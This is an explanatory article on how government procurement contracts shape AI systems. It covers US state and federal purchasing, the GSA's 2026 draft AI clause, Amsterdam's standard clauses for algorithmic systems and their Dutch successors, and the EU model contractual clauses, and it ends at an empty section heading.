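# Public procurement contract clauses as a lever on AI system behavior

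## How governments buy AI and how a contract clause could change a product

Governments get most of their artificial intelligence (AI) through public procurement, the purchase of goods and services from outside companies. An agency signs a contract with a vendor (the company that sells the system, whether or not it built the underlying model), and the contract sets the price, what the vendor must deliver, and what happens if the vendor fails to meet the terms. Some governments now add terms about the AI itself, which may require the vendor to explain how the system works, allow inspections, keep government data out of training, or make a model behave in a particular way. Supporters hope these terms will influence what vendors build without waiting for a new law, and perhaps also what they sell to other customers.

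### The stages of a purchase

Suppose a city welfare office wants software to pick out benefit claims for further review. The office, as the public buyer, first defines its need, including how many claims arrive, what staff do with them now, and how a wrong flag would harm a family. It then opens a tender, a formal competition in which it publishes its requirements and vendors bid. Before bids are due, vendors send written questions, and the office normally shares its answers with all of them. A vendor that cannot accept a draft clause often objects at this point, while the office can still rewrite the clause for every bidder. The office then scores the bids, awards the contract and signs it, sometimes after a last round of negotiation.

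The office tests the delivered system against the contract, then accepts or rejects it. Over the following years, the vendor runs and updates the software, and the office is supposed to monitor it. When the term ends, the office renews the contract, holds a new tender or does neither.

Many purchases skip part of this process. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026) describes two other routes that US states take. One is an exemption for emergencies or for products that only one vendor can supply. The other is a cooperative agreement, under which one state negotiates a contract that others adopt without repeating the competition. In 2023, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, collected more than 600 state AI contracts. Over four-fifths came through one cooperative programme, NASPO ValuePoint, which the association of state procurement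 officials runs. The average contract lasted seven years. A vendor has little reason to reopen a signed contract on worse terms, so a buyer that forgets to ask for an audit may not get another good chance until the contract ends.

### Which texts bind the vendor

A buyer can put the same wish into four kinds of text, with quite different legal effects.

| Kind of text | What the welfare office might write | Does it bind the vendor? |
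|---|---|---|
| Specification | "The system gives staff a reason for every flagged claim." | Yes, once the signed contract includes it. Before that, a bid that misses it can lose. |
| Award criterion | "Up to 15 points for the plan to test for bias." | No. It ranks the bids. The winner's plan binds only if the contract takes it in. |
| Contract clause | "The office may inspect test records on ten days' notice." | Yes, from signature. |
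| Guidance | "Staff should think about bias when they buy AI." | No. It addresses officials. |

A contract clause can be much stricter than government guidance on the same subject, as American rules on foreign AI show. Federal guidance tells agencies to make the most of AI developed in the United States. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), the main purchasing agency for the US government's civilian side, published a draft clause under which contractors could use only American systems. The clause would turn a preference into a prohibition, as Tillipman (2026) points out in *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*. A vendor that signed it and then used a foreign system would be in breach of contract, which is not the case under the guidance alone.

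San José, California, requires vendors of high-risk systems to complete an "AI FactSheet" on training data, performance and update procedures before the city buys. A false answer might expose a vendor to a claim for misrepresentation, but unless the contract refers to the sheet, the vendor has no duty to keep its answers accurate after the next update. Kim and Kesari therefore want states to require the sheet before awarding or renewing a contract, and a new version whenever the vendor retrains the model.

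Another document can override a signed clause. Vendors usually bring their own standard terms (prewritten clauses they attach to many contracts) and a use policy, which sets out what customers may do with the model. If either conflicts with the government's clause, the order of precedence determines which text prevails. If the vendor's terms rank higher and limit inspections to a yearly summary, the office's right to see test records may have little effect. For this reason, the GSA draft ranked its own clause above the contractor's policies and commercial agreements.

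### What AI clauses require, and the remedies behind them

Most AI clauses concern information, audits, data, behavior or notice of changes, and they differ widely in how much they affect the product. A vendor can satisfy an information clause by writing a document, without changing the product. An audit right lets the buyer inspect the system or the vendor's work, but it can affect the product only once someone uses it or the vendor expects someone to.

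Data clauses go further by restricting what a vendor may do with material it already holds. The GSA draft barred vendors from using government data to train or improve models for any purpose outside the contract, and it counted logs, metadata and other traces of use as government data. Within this definition, Tillipman distinguishes the telemetry a vendor needs to keep a service running, such as response times and crash rates, from records of which answers officials accept or reject. Those records can reveal what an agency is working on and what it will want to buy next, which gives the vendor an edge in later tenders. The draft exempted purely technical data but did not define the exemption's limits. It also required open data formats so that an agency could move its work to another vendor.

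Clauses about behavior apply to the model itself and are hard to draft. Under the GSA draft, an AI system could not refuse a lawful government request because of the vendor's discretionary policies, though the vendor did not have to retrain the model. But a refusal can come from the model's training, from instructions the vendor gives it, or from separate filters around it, and these cannot be cleanly separated. Some refusals exist because the vendor does not trust the model's answers on, say, medical questions. A vendor that removes those refusals to comply may then breach the draft's requirement that outputs be truthful.

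AI vendors can replace a model after the buyer has accepted it, leaving the buyer with a system that it has not tested. Notice-of-change clauses address this problem, which was less of a concern in older contracts.

If the vendor breaches a clause, the buyer normally starts by giving it a cure period, a set number of days to fix the problem. After that, depending on the contract, the buyer may withhold payment, suspend use of the system, terminate the contract or claim damages. Damages are poorly suited to AI clauses because they compensate the buyer's loss, while the loss from a wrong fraud flag falls mostly on the claimant, who is not a party to the contract. The US government has a stronger remedy in the False Claims Act, a fraud statute with triple damages, a penalty for each false claim and rewards for whistleblowers. Tillipman warns that the company holding the contract would be liable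 under the Act even if an upstream supplier controls the model.

### Six steps from clause to product

For a clause to change an AI product across the market, six things have to happen.

1. Entry: the clause gets into the signed contract.
2. Acceptance: the vendor agrees to it, without striking it out or ranking its own terms above it.
3. Alteration: the vendor changes the product, or at least its documentation.
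4. Checking: the buyer finds out whether the vendor has done so.
5. Enforcement: the buyer uses a remedy when the vendor has not.
6. Spread: the change reaches the vendor's other customers.

If each step held seven times in ten, independently of the rest, all six would hold about one time in eight. The steps are not independent, however. A vendor that expects an inspection may comply without one, so a few well-known cases of enforcement could have as much effect as many. Conversely, a vendor that has never been audited learns to ignore the audit clause. A change after signature also does not prove that the clause caused it, since the vendor may have already been about to make the change for its private customers.

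Terms that could change an AI product are scarce in government contracts. Kim and Kesari sorted 3,771 provisions from 215 AI contracts in Utah, California and Florida and found that 77% were boilerplate that could appear in any contract. Transparency provisions, which include audit rights, made up 5.3%, and provisions on fairness and accountability made up 2.4%. These are shares of provisions, not contracts. One good audit clause among fifty boilerplate ones would be enough, so the percentages don't show how many contracts lack such terms.

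A clause that requires a change to an AI product can be hard to meet because the vendor may not control the underlying model. Tillipman's example is a small firm that sells a document-analysis tool built on Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. The firm can redesign its own screens, but it cannot retrain Claude. The usual legal answer is flow-down, a duty on the main vendor to impose a clause on its subcontractors and suppliers. Here, flow-down would require the smallest company in the chain to impose terms on the largest, even though it may only have an ordinary commercial subscription with that company.

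Checking and enforcing contract clauses takes staff. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary on the Pentagon's AI strategy, says retirements, buyouts and layoffs have thinned the American purchasing workforce, and treats the loss of oversight as a risk that will compound. Michigan's experience shows why checking and enforcement matter as much as drafting. In 2013 the state bought a system called MiDAS to run unemployment insurance and detect fraud, and within two years it had wrongly accused more than 34,000 people. Kim and Kesari report that neither that contract nor the one for its replacement contained meaningful terms on transparency, bias testing or independent audit, and they argue that such terms could have exposed a false-positive rate of 93%. Even with such terms, Michigan would still have had to commission the audit, read it and switch the system off.

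Whether a contract clause changes the product for other customers depends on engineering as much as on law. Many US agencies use the same commercial models as private customers, through a programming interface. If the vendor alters that shared model, everyone who uses it receives the change, but if it builds a separate government version or adds an instruction for one account, other customers are unaffected. Cooperative purchasing spreads contract wording across dozens of governments, but the product can stay the same.

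### Where a buyer's leverage comes from

A buyer can win a contract term when the vendor would lose more by refusing it than by accepting it. Rival vendors help because the buyer can turn to one of them, but they are often missing. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) found that US agencies had awarded a significant number of AI contracts without competition. The researchers read this as a sign that the agencies thought only one firm could do the work.

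Switching costs, however, weaken the buyer's leverage, and they grow with time. Staff learn the vendor's system and forget the process underneath it, and the agency may not be able to export its data in usable form. Arkansas could not explain the details of a model that determined Medicaid benefits. Idaho refused to disclose its benefits formula on the ground that it was a vendor's trade secret. A buyer in that position would struggle to use its right to terminate the contract.

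Governments can also pool their demand. The GovAI Coalition, which San José launched in 2023, has more than 3,000 members from 900 government agencies and keeps vendors off its procurement committee. Pooling makes the first negotiation more important, because every state that joins a lead state's contract inherits its clauses, whether strong or weak.

Some figures are available on the remaining factor, the buyer's share of the vendor's sales. Denford and colleagues counted 1,743 US federal contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their description and start dates between September 2023 and March 2026. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion to these contracts, which could grow to $91.8 billion if fully used. The Defense Department held 98.9% of that potential value. All civilian agencies together held roughly $1 billion, including $138 million at the Department of Health and Human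 Services.

These totals depend heavily on method. A keyword search, for example, misses AI features inside ordinary software contracts. GovWin's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025) put federal AI commitments at $5.6 billion for those three fiscal years, with growth of only 6%, while Denford and colleagues had found $675 million for the twenty months from January 2022. The difference in period cannot explain a gap that large. By either estimate, the federal government is a small customer. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) cites a forecast that worldwide AI spending will reach about $2.5 trillion in 2026. More than half of that is for infrastructure, but two and a half years of federal commitments are less than 1% of even the remaining trillion or so.

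The public sector's share of revenue varies widely between vendors. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, took $953 million of its $2.31 billion revenue, or about 41%, from the US government in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Palantir’s US commercial revenue tops government for the first time*). Anthropic's executives told a court in March 2026 that they expected more than half a billion dollars a year from public-sector customers, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. The company's total revenue was then running at over $19 billion a year, according to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Sues Pentagon Over Supply-Chain Risk Blacklist*. Anthropic's two figures do not cover quite the same period, but they put the public sector's share near 3%.

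*Federal AI Spending in 2026*, by Dawson, Denford and Desouza, lists Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC as the largest holders of federal AI contracts by value. None of the five is a leading developer of general-purpose models, so the federal government has the most leverage over companies one step removed from those developers.

A government can also put pressure on a vendor through the vendor's other customers. After the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over permitted uses, the company's executives estimated that the label could cost it between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and others dependent on the department, and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Those estimates may be too high, since Anthropic was suing over the label and had reason to stress its losses, and its revenue later passed $30 billion,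 according to Quartz's *After the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the AI startup sued*. The threat came from the power to blacklist a vendor, which a national defense ministry has but a welfare office does not.

### Purchasing as a form of regulation

In a March 2026 executive order, California's governor called procurement "one of the most powerful tools available to governments" to shape markets. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* (2026) presents the order as a way around years of inconclusive argument over AI rules. Kim and Kesari argue more practically that a state can adopt clauses under powers it already has, and that a principle won in one negotiation can carry over to the next product because the same vendors keep returning. Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* argues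 that purchasing requirements can affect a capability's design, whereas a military weapons review assesses whether the finished capability is lawful. Governments have also used purchasing to pursue environmental and security goals, with measured effects in some cases.

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, thinks regulation by contract wrongly assumes that the buyer is strong enough to set rules. *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that the buyer relies on standards written by industry, and that the vendor has more power than the buyer to set the contract's benchmarks and then controls the self-assessments against them. The buyer also has to discipline both the vendor and its own organisation. In the welfare office, for example, the purchasing officer would have to restrain colleagues who want the software running by spring.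 *AI regulation by contract*, Sanchez-Graells's submission to the UK Parliament, adds that this takes legal, ethical and technical skill well beyond what earlier uses of purchasing, such as enforcing labour standards, required.

Part of this complaint is about capacity, which more money and pooled purchasing could in principle address. But central buying brings governance problems of its own, and Sanchez-Graells, in *Regulating public and private interactions in public sector digitalisation through procurement*, thinks it is unlikely to fully restore the balance of power. The GSA draft suggests another difficulty, which is that any administration can use contract clauses to change vendors' behavior without legislation, whatever its purpose. Tillipman accepts that the best defense of the draft is that most agencies cannot negotiate well and so need a strong default. Yet the same default required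 AI to be a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" and let the government test for ideological content by methods it need not disclose.

Governing AI through contracts is also open to a democratic objection, because contracts bind only those who sign them and the parties can amend them without public debate. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, adds that enforcement comes late, since a contractor in a dispute with the US government must typically keep performing and seek money afterwards. This delay is a problem for vendors trying to restrain the government's use of AI. It is less of a problem when the government is restraining the vendor, because the government can withhold payment in the meantime. The democratic objection applies in both cases.

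Sanchez-Graells would give the job to an independent authority. A parliament could create one, but a city that has to sign a contract next month cannot, and usually its only choice is whether to include a clause. Clauses may also make it less likely that a parliament will create the authority. According to the University of Bristol's summary of a 2024 book by Sanchez-Graells, the book argues that regulation by contract creates "a false sense of security". If that is right, a clause that nobody checks is worse than no clause, because it lets officials and legislators believe that someone is already watching the vendor.

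## Amsterdam's clauses for algorithmic systems

The City of Amsterdam's standard clauses for buying algorithmic systems became the basis of the EU's model clauses and of several sets of Dutch purchasing terms. Amsterdam's text has nine short articles, meant to give a city enough information to explain and check the software it buys while protecting the vendor's trade secrets.

### Who wrote the clauses, and when

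Amsterdam uses algorithms for tasks such as parking control and spotting rubbish in the street. The highest Dutch administrative court ruled that a public body using such a system must be able to explain how the system reached a particular result, according to slides from a European Commission webinar (2021). A city that buys its system can do this only if the vendor supplies the information, which vendors often regard as a trade secret.

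Ethics guidelines all named transparency as a principle, but NGI's *Public procurement conditions for trustworthy AI and algorithmic systems*, an account of the project from about June 2021, raises the question of what transparency means in practice. A contract has to define it, because a vendor cannot price or perform an undefined duty.

Linda van de Fliert of the city's Chief Technology Office led the work, according to her profile at Creative Bureaucracy, a festival for public servants. Legal and procurement experts, suppliers and developers took part. Jeroen Naves, a technology lawyer at the firm Pels Rijcken, explained the legal side at the Commission's webinar and later worked on the European version. *Instruments for trustworthy Algorithmic Systems* (Prinsen and Naves, 2023) describes the clauses as one of four instruments, along with a governance framework, an audit framework and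 a public register of algorithms.

Sources disagree about the date of Amsterdam's clauses. *Drafting standard clauses for the procurement of AI* (Naves, 2023) and the Procurement of AI Community's *Draft EU Clauses* (2023) both give 2018. NGI dates the start of the work to late 2019, and ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, cites the clauses as a 2021 text.

Amsterdam most likely drafted its clauses between late 2019 and spring 2020, and late 2019 fits the other evidence best. In June 2019 a junior minister told parliament that the city wanted to develop frameworks for testing the algorithms it had made or bought (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van de leden Middendorp en Van den Bosch*, 2019), which suggests that it had not finished the clauses in 2018. The city's draft also refers to IT purchasing terms registered in September 2017. The city reissued those terms on 27 May 2020 (Gemeente Amsterdam,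 2020), so the draft is probably older than that. Both sources for the 2018 date come from the project that wrote the European version, and they may rest on a single recollection. The clauses were online by June 2021.

### Which systems the clauses cover

The clauses exist in two nearly identical Dutch versions. Gemeente Amsterdam's draft, *Contractbepalingen in aanvulling op de GIBIT*, supplements the city's general IT purchasing terms and prevails over them in a conflict. *Modelbepalingen voor gemeenten voor verantwoord gebruik van Algoritmische toepassingen* contains model provisions that any Dutch municipality can use.

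Both define an algorithmic system as software that automatically makes predictions, makes decisions or gives advice using data analysis, statistics or self-learning logic. This definition includes fixed scoring rules as well as neural networks. The clauses apply when a city uses such a system to make or prepare decisions that significantly affect residents, visitors or local organisations. They also apply to enforcement, fraud investigation and decisions about the city's own staff.

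The model provisions apply equally whether the vendor supplies a product, a service or custom development. If the vendor sells several programs together, the whole bundle counts as the system unless the parties agree otherwise. Van de Fliert (2021), in *Political Framework of Digital Rights for the public buyer*, advised buyers to explain with examples why the definition is so broad, and to hold algorithms built in-house to the same transparency requirements.

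### Data, warranties and risk

Article 2 covers the system's data. If the city supplied the data, the vendor must take reasonable measures to process it properly. If the data came from elsewhere, the vendor has a stricter duty and must ensure that the data is properly collected and processed. In both cases, the vendor must use a reasoned approach that aims to prevent errors and undesired bias as far as reasonably possible. If the system existed before the contract, the vendor warrants that it has already done this. The article contains no numerical test for bias.

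Under article 3, the city owns the data it supplies and the data generated under the contract, and the vendor may not use either for other purposes. The parties can agree to relax the ban on using generated data, and a vendor that wants to improve its product has reason to ask for this. On request, the vendor must return the data or destroy it and prove that it has done so. The city chooses a common file format and pays a reasonable fee for any conversion, but the vendor may not delay its work because of a disagreement over the amount.

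In article 4, the vendor declares that the system complies with the law, follows a reasoned approach, works accurately and correctly, and suits its intended use. The intended use is the problem the city defined beforehand, so a vague definition weakens the warranty. The article also sets no threshold for accuracy. In slides from 2021, Naves explains that the clauses concentrate on process, especially risk management, because technical standards were still under development.

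Article 6 requires an up-to-date risk management strategy that suits the system. The vendor must identify the main risks of the city's use of the system and take measures against them. Where relevant, it must consider discrimination, data protection and the city's ability to keep control of the system. It must also document the work well enough for an auditor to check it.

Article 7 extends these duties over the life of the contract. The vendor must keep the system up to the article 4 standard, monitor whether the risks and measures are still current, and report new risks. In the model provisions, the article applies if the vendor offers the system as a service *or* maintains it. In Gemeente Amsterdam's draft, it applies only if the vendor delivers a service *and* that service includes maintenance, which leaves out a city that runs the software on its own servers under a separate maintenance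 contract.

### Three kinds of transparency

Article 5 divides information about the system into three kinds and sets separate rules for who may see each. NGI describes this separation of accountability information from company secrets as the main novelty of the clauses.

Procedural transparency covers the system's purpose and how the vendor developed it. It includes the choices and assumptions made, the categories of data, the provision for human intervention, the risks found and the measures against them, and the companies involved. The vendor must supply this information on first request. The city may share or publish all of it, and can require the vendor to fill in an entry in a public register.

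Technical transparency concerns how the system works inside. It covers source code, specifications, performance, the data used in development and how the vendor obtained and edited it, and the reasons for choosing a particular model and its parameters. The city may ask for this information only as far as an audit requires. It must keep business secrets confidential and destroy them afterwards, unless the law prevents this or the city needs them in a dispute with the vendor or a third party.

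Source code gets additional protection. The vendor can refuse to give it to the city and instead give it to an independent third party, which carries out the audit on the city's behalf. The city chooses and hires that party, but the vendor bears any extra cost and may have to pay an advance, which gives it a financial reason to hand the code directly to the city.

Explainability requires the city to be able to explain, at all times, why the system reached an individual result. The vendor must cooperate fully and supply everything necessary. Unless the parties expressly agree otherwise, the explanation includes the main factors behind the result and the changes to the input that would have produced a different one. It must also include the technical information that the city needs to defend its decision in an objection or appeal, and that the other party in those proceedings needs to test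 the decision. The city may publish what it receives for this purpose.

The duty to provide explanations could affect the product more than any other duty in the text. During the contract, all the duties in article 5 are obligations of result. A vendor whose model cannot produce the required explanations is therefore in breach however hard it has tried, so it has to choose a different model, add an explanation method or negotiate the requirement away. The same applies to a vendor that builds on another company's model. The clauses do not require it to pass the duty on to its supplier, but it cannot use the supplier's refusal to cooperate as an excuse. One weakness is that the article names no method for checking that the factors in an explanation are the ones that actually affected the score.

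When information fits more than one kind, the city may choose whichever rule it prefers. For example, if a model's parameters are necessary to explain a decision, the city can request them under the explainability rule, which allows publication, instead of the technical transparency rule, which does not. Trade secrets are therefore less protected than they appear from the audit rules alone.

During the contract, the vendor normally gets no extra payment for meeting its duties under article 5, so it has to include the cost in its bid. When the contract ends, those duties become best-efforts obligations, and the city has to pay a reasonable fee for the work.

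### The audit right

Article 8 requires the vendor to cooperate at all times with an audit or other check. The vendor must provide technical and procedural transparency, show how it managed risk, make staff available for interviews and open its premises. The city may audit the vendor once per calendar year, itself or through an independent auditor. This limit refers only to audits, so a city could argue that lighter checks fall outside it.

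The city then reports on how far the vendor has complied. If it finds a breach, it sets a reasonable repair period in the report, and a vendor that misses the deadline is automatically in default. Under Dutch municipal IT terms, default can lead to damages and termination, but the buyer ordinarily has to send a formal notice with a new deadline first. Here the report replaces that notice. The clauses themselves contain no fixed penalty.

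The model provisions have a drafting flaw here. The audit report covers every obligation in the contract, but the duty to repair applies only to breaches of "this article", the article on audits. Under a literal reading, a vendor that cooperates with the audit could leave a biased dataset uncorrected without automatically being in default. A court might well interpret the duty more broadly. Amsterdam's draft avoids the problem by referring to the clauses as a whole.

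The city may publish the report's conclusions, and this right overrides its duty of confidentiality. A vendor with many public customers may fear publication more than damages under a single contract.

The city pays the auditor. The vendor supplies technical and procedural information at its own expense, but can charge a reasonable fee for other work, such as making staff available for interviews. It loses the fee if the audit shows that it broke the clauses in essential respects.

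### A resident appeals a fraud score

Suppose the welfare office from the earlier example has bought its software as a service under the model provisions. The tool scores each benefit claim from 0 to 100, and staff investigate any claim above 70. One resident's claim scores 82. After an investigation the office stops the benefit, and the resident objects and then goes to court.

| Article | What the office can demand | What it cannot demand |
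|---|---|---|
| 2. Data quality | In an audit, evidence of a reasoned approach to bias in the training data | Equal error rates across neighbourhoods |
| 3. Data rights | The scores and records produced under the contract, in a common format | Ownership of data the vendor collected elsewhere |
| 4. Warranties | A tool that works accurately and suits the problem the office defined | A particular accuracy rate, unless another part of the contract sets one |
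| 5. Procedural transparency | The data categories, assumptions, known risks and role of staff, all of which it may publish | The source code |
| 5. Technical transparency | Code, training data and performance figures for an audit | The same material for general use, or direct delivery of code if the vendor prefers a third party |
| 5. Explainability | The main reasons for the 82, and what would have brought the score below 70 | A different score |
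| 6 and 7. Risk | Proof of the risk work, and notice of new risks | Notice of every update to the model |
| 8. Audit | One audit this year, repair of breaches, and publication of the conclusions | A second full audit before January |

The vendor might report that three changes of address and a mismatch between declared and recorded income raised the score, and that with one change of address it would have been 64. The resident can then contest specific factors, for example because two of the moves were between shelters or the income record belonged to somebody else.

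If the resident's lawyer asks for the source code, the office's answer depends on why it holds the code. Code obtained for an audit is confidential, but the exception for disputes with a third party arguably covers this appeal if the office itself needs the code to defend the decision. The resident's need alone does not trigger that exception, but it is relevant to the explainability requirement, which covers the information an interested party needs to test the decision.

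Timing may also be a problem for the office. If it audited the vendor in March and the appeal raises a new suspicion of bias in September, it must wait until January for another full audit. If the contract expires while the case is in court, the vendor only has to make its best efforts to help, and it can charge for them. A city that expects long appeals would benefit from getting explanations when it makes each decision.

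The resident is not a party to the contract and cannot enforce it. If the office never asks the vendor for an explanation, the resident's remedy is against the office.

### Dutch successors to the clauses

According to NGI, several Dutch municipalities, regional governments and agencies were introducing the clauses by mid-2021 and collecting feedback from suppliers for a second version. Gemeente 's-Hertogenbosch's *Modelbepalingen voor gemeenten voor verantwoord gebruik van Algoritmische toepassingen* is a copy of the model provisions, dated 1 December 2022 and marked final. Amsterdam also drafted a variant, *Contractbepalingen in aanvulling op de AI*, apparently to supplement its general purchasing terms. The "AI" in the title is a Dutch abbreviation and does not mean artificial intelligence.

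Several of these texts are on TenderNed, the Dutch platform for public tenders, so buyers did present the clauses to bidders. However, a tender document does not show whether the winner signed the clauses unchanged or what it then delivered.

Copying can also introduce errors into a clause. The province of Noord-Holland adopted its version on 16 May 2023, which follows the model closely but omits the paragraph on procedural transparency. The omission looks accidental, because Provincie Noord-Holland (2023) still defines procedural transparency, mentions it in the audit article, and numbers its cross-references as if the paragraph were there. Without the paragraph, the province can obtain procedural transparency information through an audit but has no general right to request and publish it, or to make the vendor fill in a register. The rule that lets audit conclusions override confidentiality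 also refers to the wrong paragraph, the one on source code.

The longest Dutch version comes from Bergen op Zoom, a much smaller city than Amsterdam. Its *Contractbepalingen in aanvulling op de inkoopvoorwaarden voor verantwoord gebruik van Algoritmische toepassingen* (2025) keeps the nine articles and adds a tenth on training. The vendor must teach municipal staff how the system works, what it can and cannot do, and what its risks are, with materials in Dutch. The vendor performs most duties in the clauses for free but charges for training, at the contract rate or, if there is none, its normal market rate.

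Other additions in the 2025 text repair weaknesses in the model that 's-Hertogenbosch copied in 2022:

- The vendor must report changes to the system's techniques, data, variables, sources or context of use, as well as new risks.
- The duty to repair covers the whole contract, and the city may check the repair.
- The vendor cannot send source code to a third party if the code is already open source.
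- The vendor completes a short questionnaire that gives a first estimate of the system's risk under the EU's AI Act.

If the city concludes from the questionnaire that the system could harm fundamental rights, the vendor must cooperate with a human rights or ethics assessment and take the mitigating measures the city considers advisable. Bergen op Zoom can therefore require changes to a system that meets every other term. Under the earlier versions, a city can require changes only to repair a breach.

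The clauses have their widest reach through GIBIT, the standard IT purchasing terms of VNG, the association of Dutch municipalities. Gemeente Zwolle adopted the 2023 edition on VNG's advice, and Gemeente Roosendaal's *Inkoopvoorwaarden GIBIT 2023* (2025) did the same. Gemeente Nijmegen's *Besluit Algemene inkoopvoorwaarden voor producten en diensten ICT 2023* (2024) contains the full text. The opening definitions repeat Amsterdam's definition of an algorithmic system almost word for word, and article 13, on algorithms, keeps Amsterdam's unusual phrase about "socially constructed distortion" in data.

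Article 13 requires the vendor to guarantee that the data processing is lawful, that a structured approach limits bias as far as reasonably possible, and that the system "is accurate". These guarantees are stricter than Amsterdam's declarations, because a guarantee under GIBIT is an obligation of result and the vendor must prove that it is not responsible for a failure. On request and at no extra charge, the vendor must supply "meaningful quantitative and qualitative information" about the data and models. It must also explain individual results in enough detail that "the conclusion/decision can if necessary be tested in court". The buyer may share all of this with third parties.

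GIBIT is more favorable to vendors in other respects. A vendor may not process the buyer's data for its own purposes, but it may use information derived from that data to enrich the system and improve its processes, provided nobody can trace the information to the buyer. Amsterdam's text has no such exception.

The GIBIT audit right extends to the algorithm and its data and has no yearly limit, but it is harder to use. The buyer must first ask the vendor for information and give a reason. For a standard online service, it must first ask for the vendor's annual third-party statement or certificate. The buyer can then audit only if it still has reasonable doubt or another legitimate interest, such as a legal duty. An independent expert bound to secrecy carries out the audit, and the buyer pays both sides' costs unless the expert finds a significant failing. GIBIT gives no express right to publish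 the conclusions.

GIBIT's order of precedence is also less favorable to the buyer. Amsterdam's clauses override the city's IT terms, whereas article 13 is part of the GIBIT terms, which rank below the signed agreement and its annexes. GIBIT rejects the vendor's own general conditions, but license terms for third-party software take precedence over all other terms for that software if the vendor disclosed them with its offer.

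GIBIT defines third-party software as software that the vendor does not own and whose developer it cannot compel to make changes. A general-purpose language model inside a small firm's product seems to fit this definition. If the vendor shows that a fault in such software caused a defect, the defect does not count against the vendor unless the vendor should have known of the fault and could reasonably have avoided its effect.

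## The EU model contractual clauses for AI

The EU model contractual clauses for AI are terms that public bodies in the EU can attach to contracts with AI vendors. They grew out of Amsterdam's nine articles, but most of their wording now comes from the AI Act, the 2024 EU law that regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose.

### From Amsterdam's text to a European one

Jeroen Naves, the lawyer who had presented Amsterdam's clauses at the Commission's webinar, also drafted the European ones. He published a first version, *Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of artificial intelligence* (Naves, 2023), in April 2023 to collect comments, and a revised draft under the same title (Naves, 2023) on 29 September. The AI Act was still a proposal, and Naves warned that the clauses would need another revision once the EU had finalized the law.

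The EU adopted the AI Act on 13 June 2024. The European Commission published the current clauses, dated February 2025, on 5 March 2025. Its page *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* offers a full version for high-risk AI systems, a light version for other systems and a commentary on how to use both. High-risk systems are those in categories on which the Act places its heaviest duties short of a ban.

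No law obliges a public buyer to use the clauses. The 2023 drafts named Naves as their developer and disclaimed any official status. According to the disclaimer in the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), the Commission created the current text, but the text remains a working document that "does not reflect an official position of the European Commission". Anyone who uses it is fully responsible for that use.

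### The high-risk version, article by article

The high-risk version has 21 articles. Articles 2 to 8 set requirements for the system, and article 9 obliges the vendor to meet them from delivery until the contract ends.

**Risk management (article 2).** Before delivery, the vendor must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. It must remove each risk through design as far as technically feasible and control whatever remains. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance, in the buyer's environment if the buyer asks. The vendor decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The 2023 draft required the vendor to judge this "reasonably", but the 2025 text omits the word, which makes the decision harder to challenge.

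**Data governance (article 3).** For systems trained on data, the vendor must examine its datasets for bias and ensure that they are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. According to a drafting note, the article presupposes that the vendor or its subcontractors have full access to the datasets. A small firm that builds on another company's general-purpose model usually lacks that access, and the clauses contain no alternative wording for that situation.

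**Documentation (article 4).** The technical documentation must allow the buyer or a third party to assess whether the system complies. Annex C lists the required contents, including the main design choices, the origin of the training data, signed test reports and the license terms of any pretrained model from another company. The vendor must update the documents at least after every "substantial modification", which excludes changes the vendor planned for in its initial assessment. The buyer may therefore know that the vendor intends to retrain the model without knowing when it has done so.

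**Logging (article 5).** The system must record events automatically. The vendor keeps the logs it controls until the contract ends and then hands them over. Live access for the buyer is optional.

**Transparency and human oversight (articles 6 and 7).** The buyer must be able to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. The buyer's staff must be able to override any output and stop the system safely. The vendor must also help them guard against automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output. One paragraph of article 7 calls for "either one or both of the following types of measures", but no list follows, apparently because of a copying error.

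Article 8 requires the system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently. The parties must write the actual levels and measures into annexes.

**Quality management and conformity (articles 10, 11 and 13).** The vendor needs written procedures for design, testing, data handling and incident reports. It must also carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system and its documentation meet the requirements. The vendor does this itself and repeats it after any substantial modification. If the vendor has reason to think the system breaches the clauses, it must correct the problem immediately and tell the buyer.

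The 2023 draft of article 14, on explaining individual decisions, kept Amsterdam's requirement that an explanation include at least the key factors and the changes that would have altered the result. The 2025 version dropped this minimum and made the whole article optional. If included, the article requires the vendor to help the buyer give a "clear and meaningful explanation" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The vendor must also supply the technical information needed to explain a particular output, and a further option adds source code and training data. A welfare office that wants to tell a claimant which change would have brought the score below 70 would be wise to add that requirement to the contract.

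**Data rights (articles 15 to 18).** As in Amsterdam's text, the vendor may not reuse the buyer's data for other purposes unless Annex B allows it. On request, the vendor must also hand over its own and third-party datasets used in development, unless Annex B provides otherwise. Amsterdam's text has no such default, and a vendor with valuable training data will want Annex B to exclude that data. The vendor also indemnifies the buyer against claims that the buyer's use of the system infringes someone's intellectual property or data protection rights. The 2023 version covered only claims about datasets.

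**Register and audit (articles 19 and 20).** An optional article lets the buyer publish the documentation in a register of AI systems. The audit article closely follows Amsterdam's, but the buyer can audit once a year *or* in connection with a substantial modification. It also repeats the flaw in the Dutch model provisions, under which the vendor is automatically in default only for breaching the audit article itself. Article 13 still obliges the vendor to correct other breaches, but without automatic default.

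The buyer pays the auditor. It also pays the vendor's reasonable audit costs unless the audit finds a breach. Article 21 rules out extra fees for most other work under the clauses.

### What repeats the AI Act, and what the light version drops

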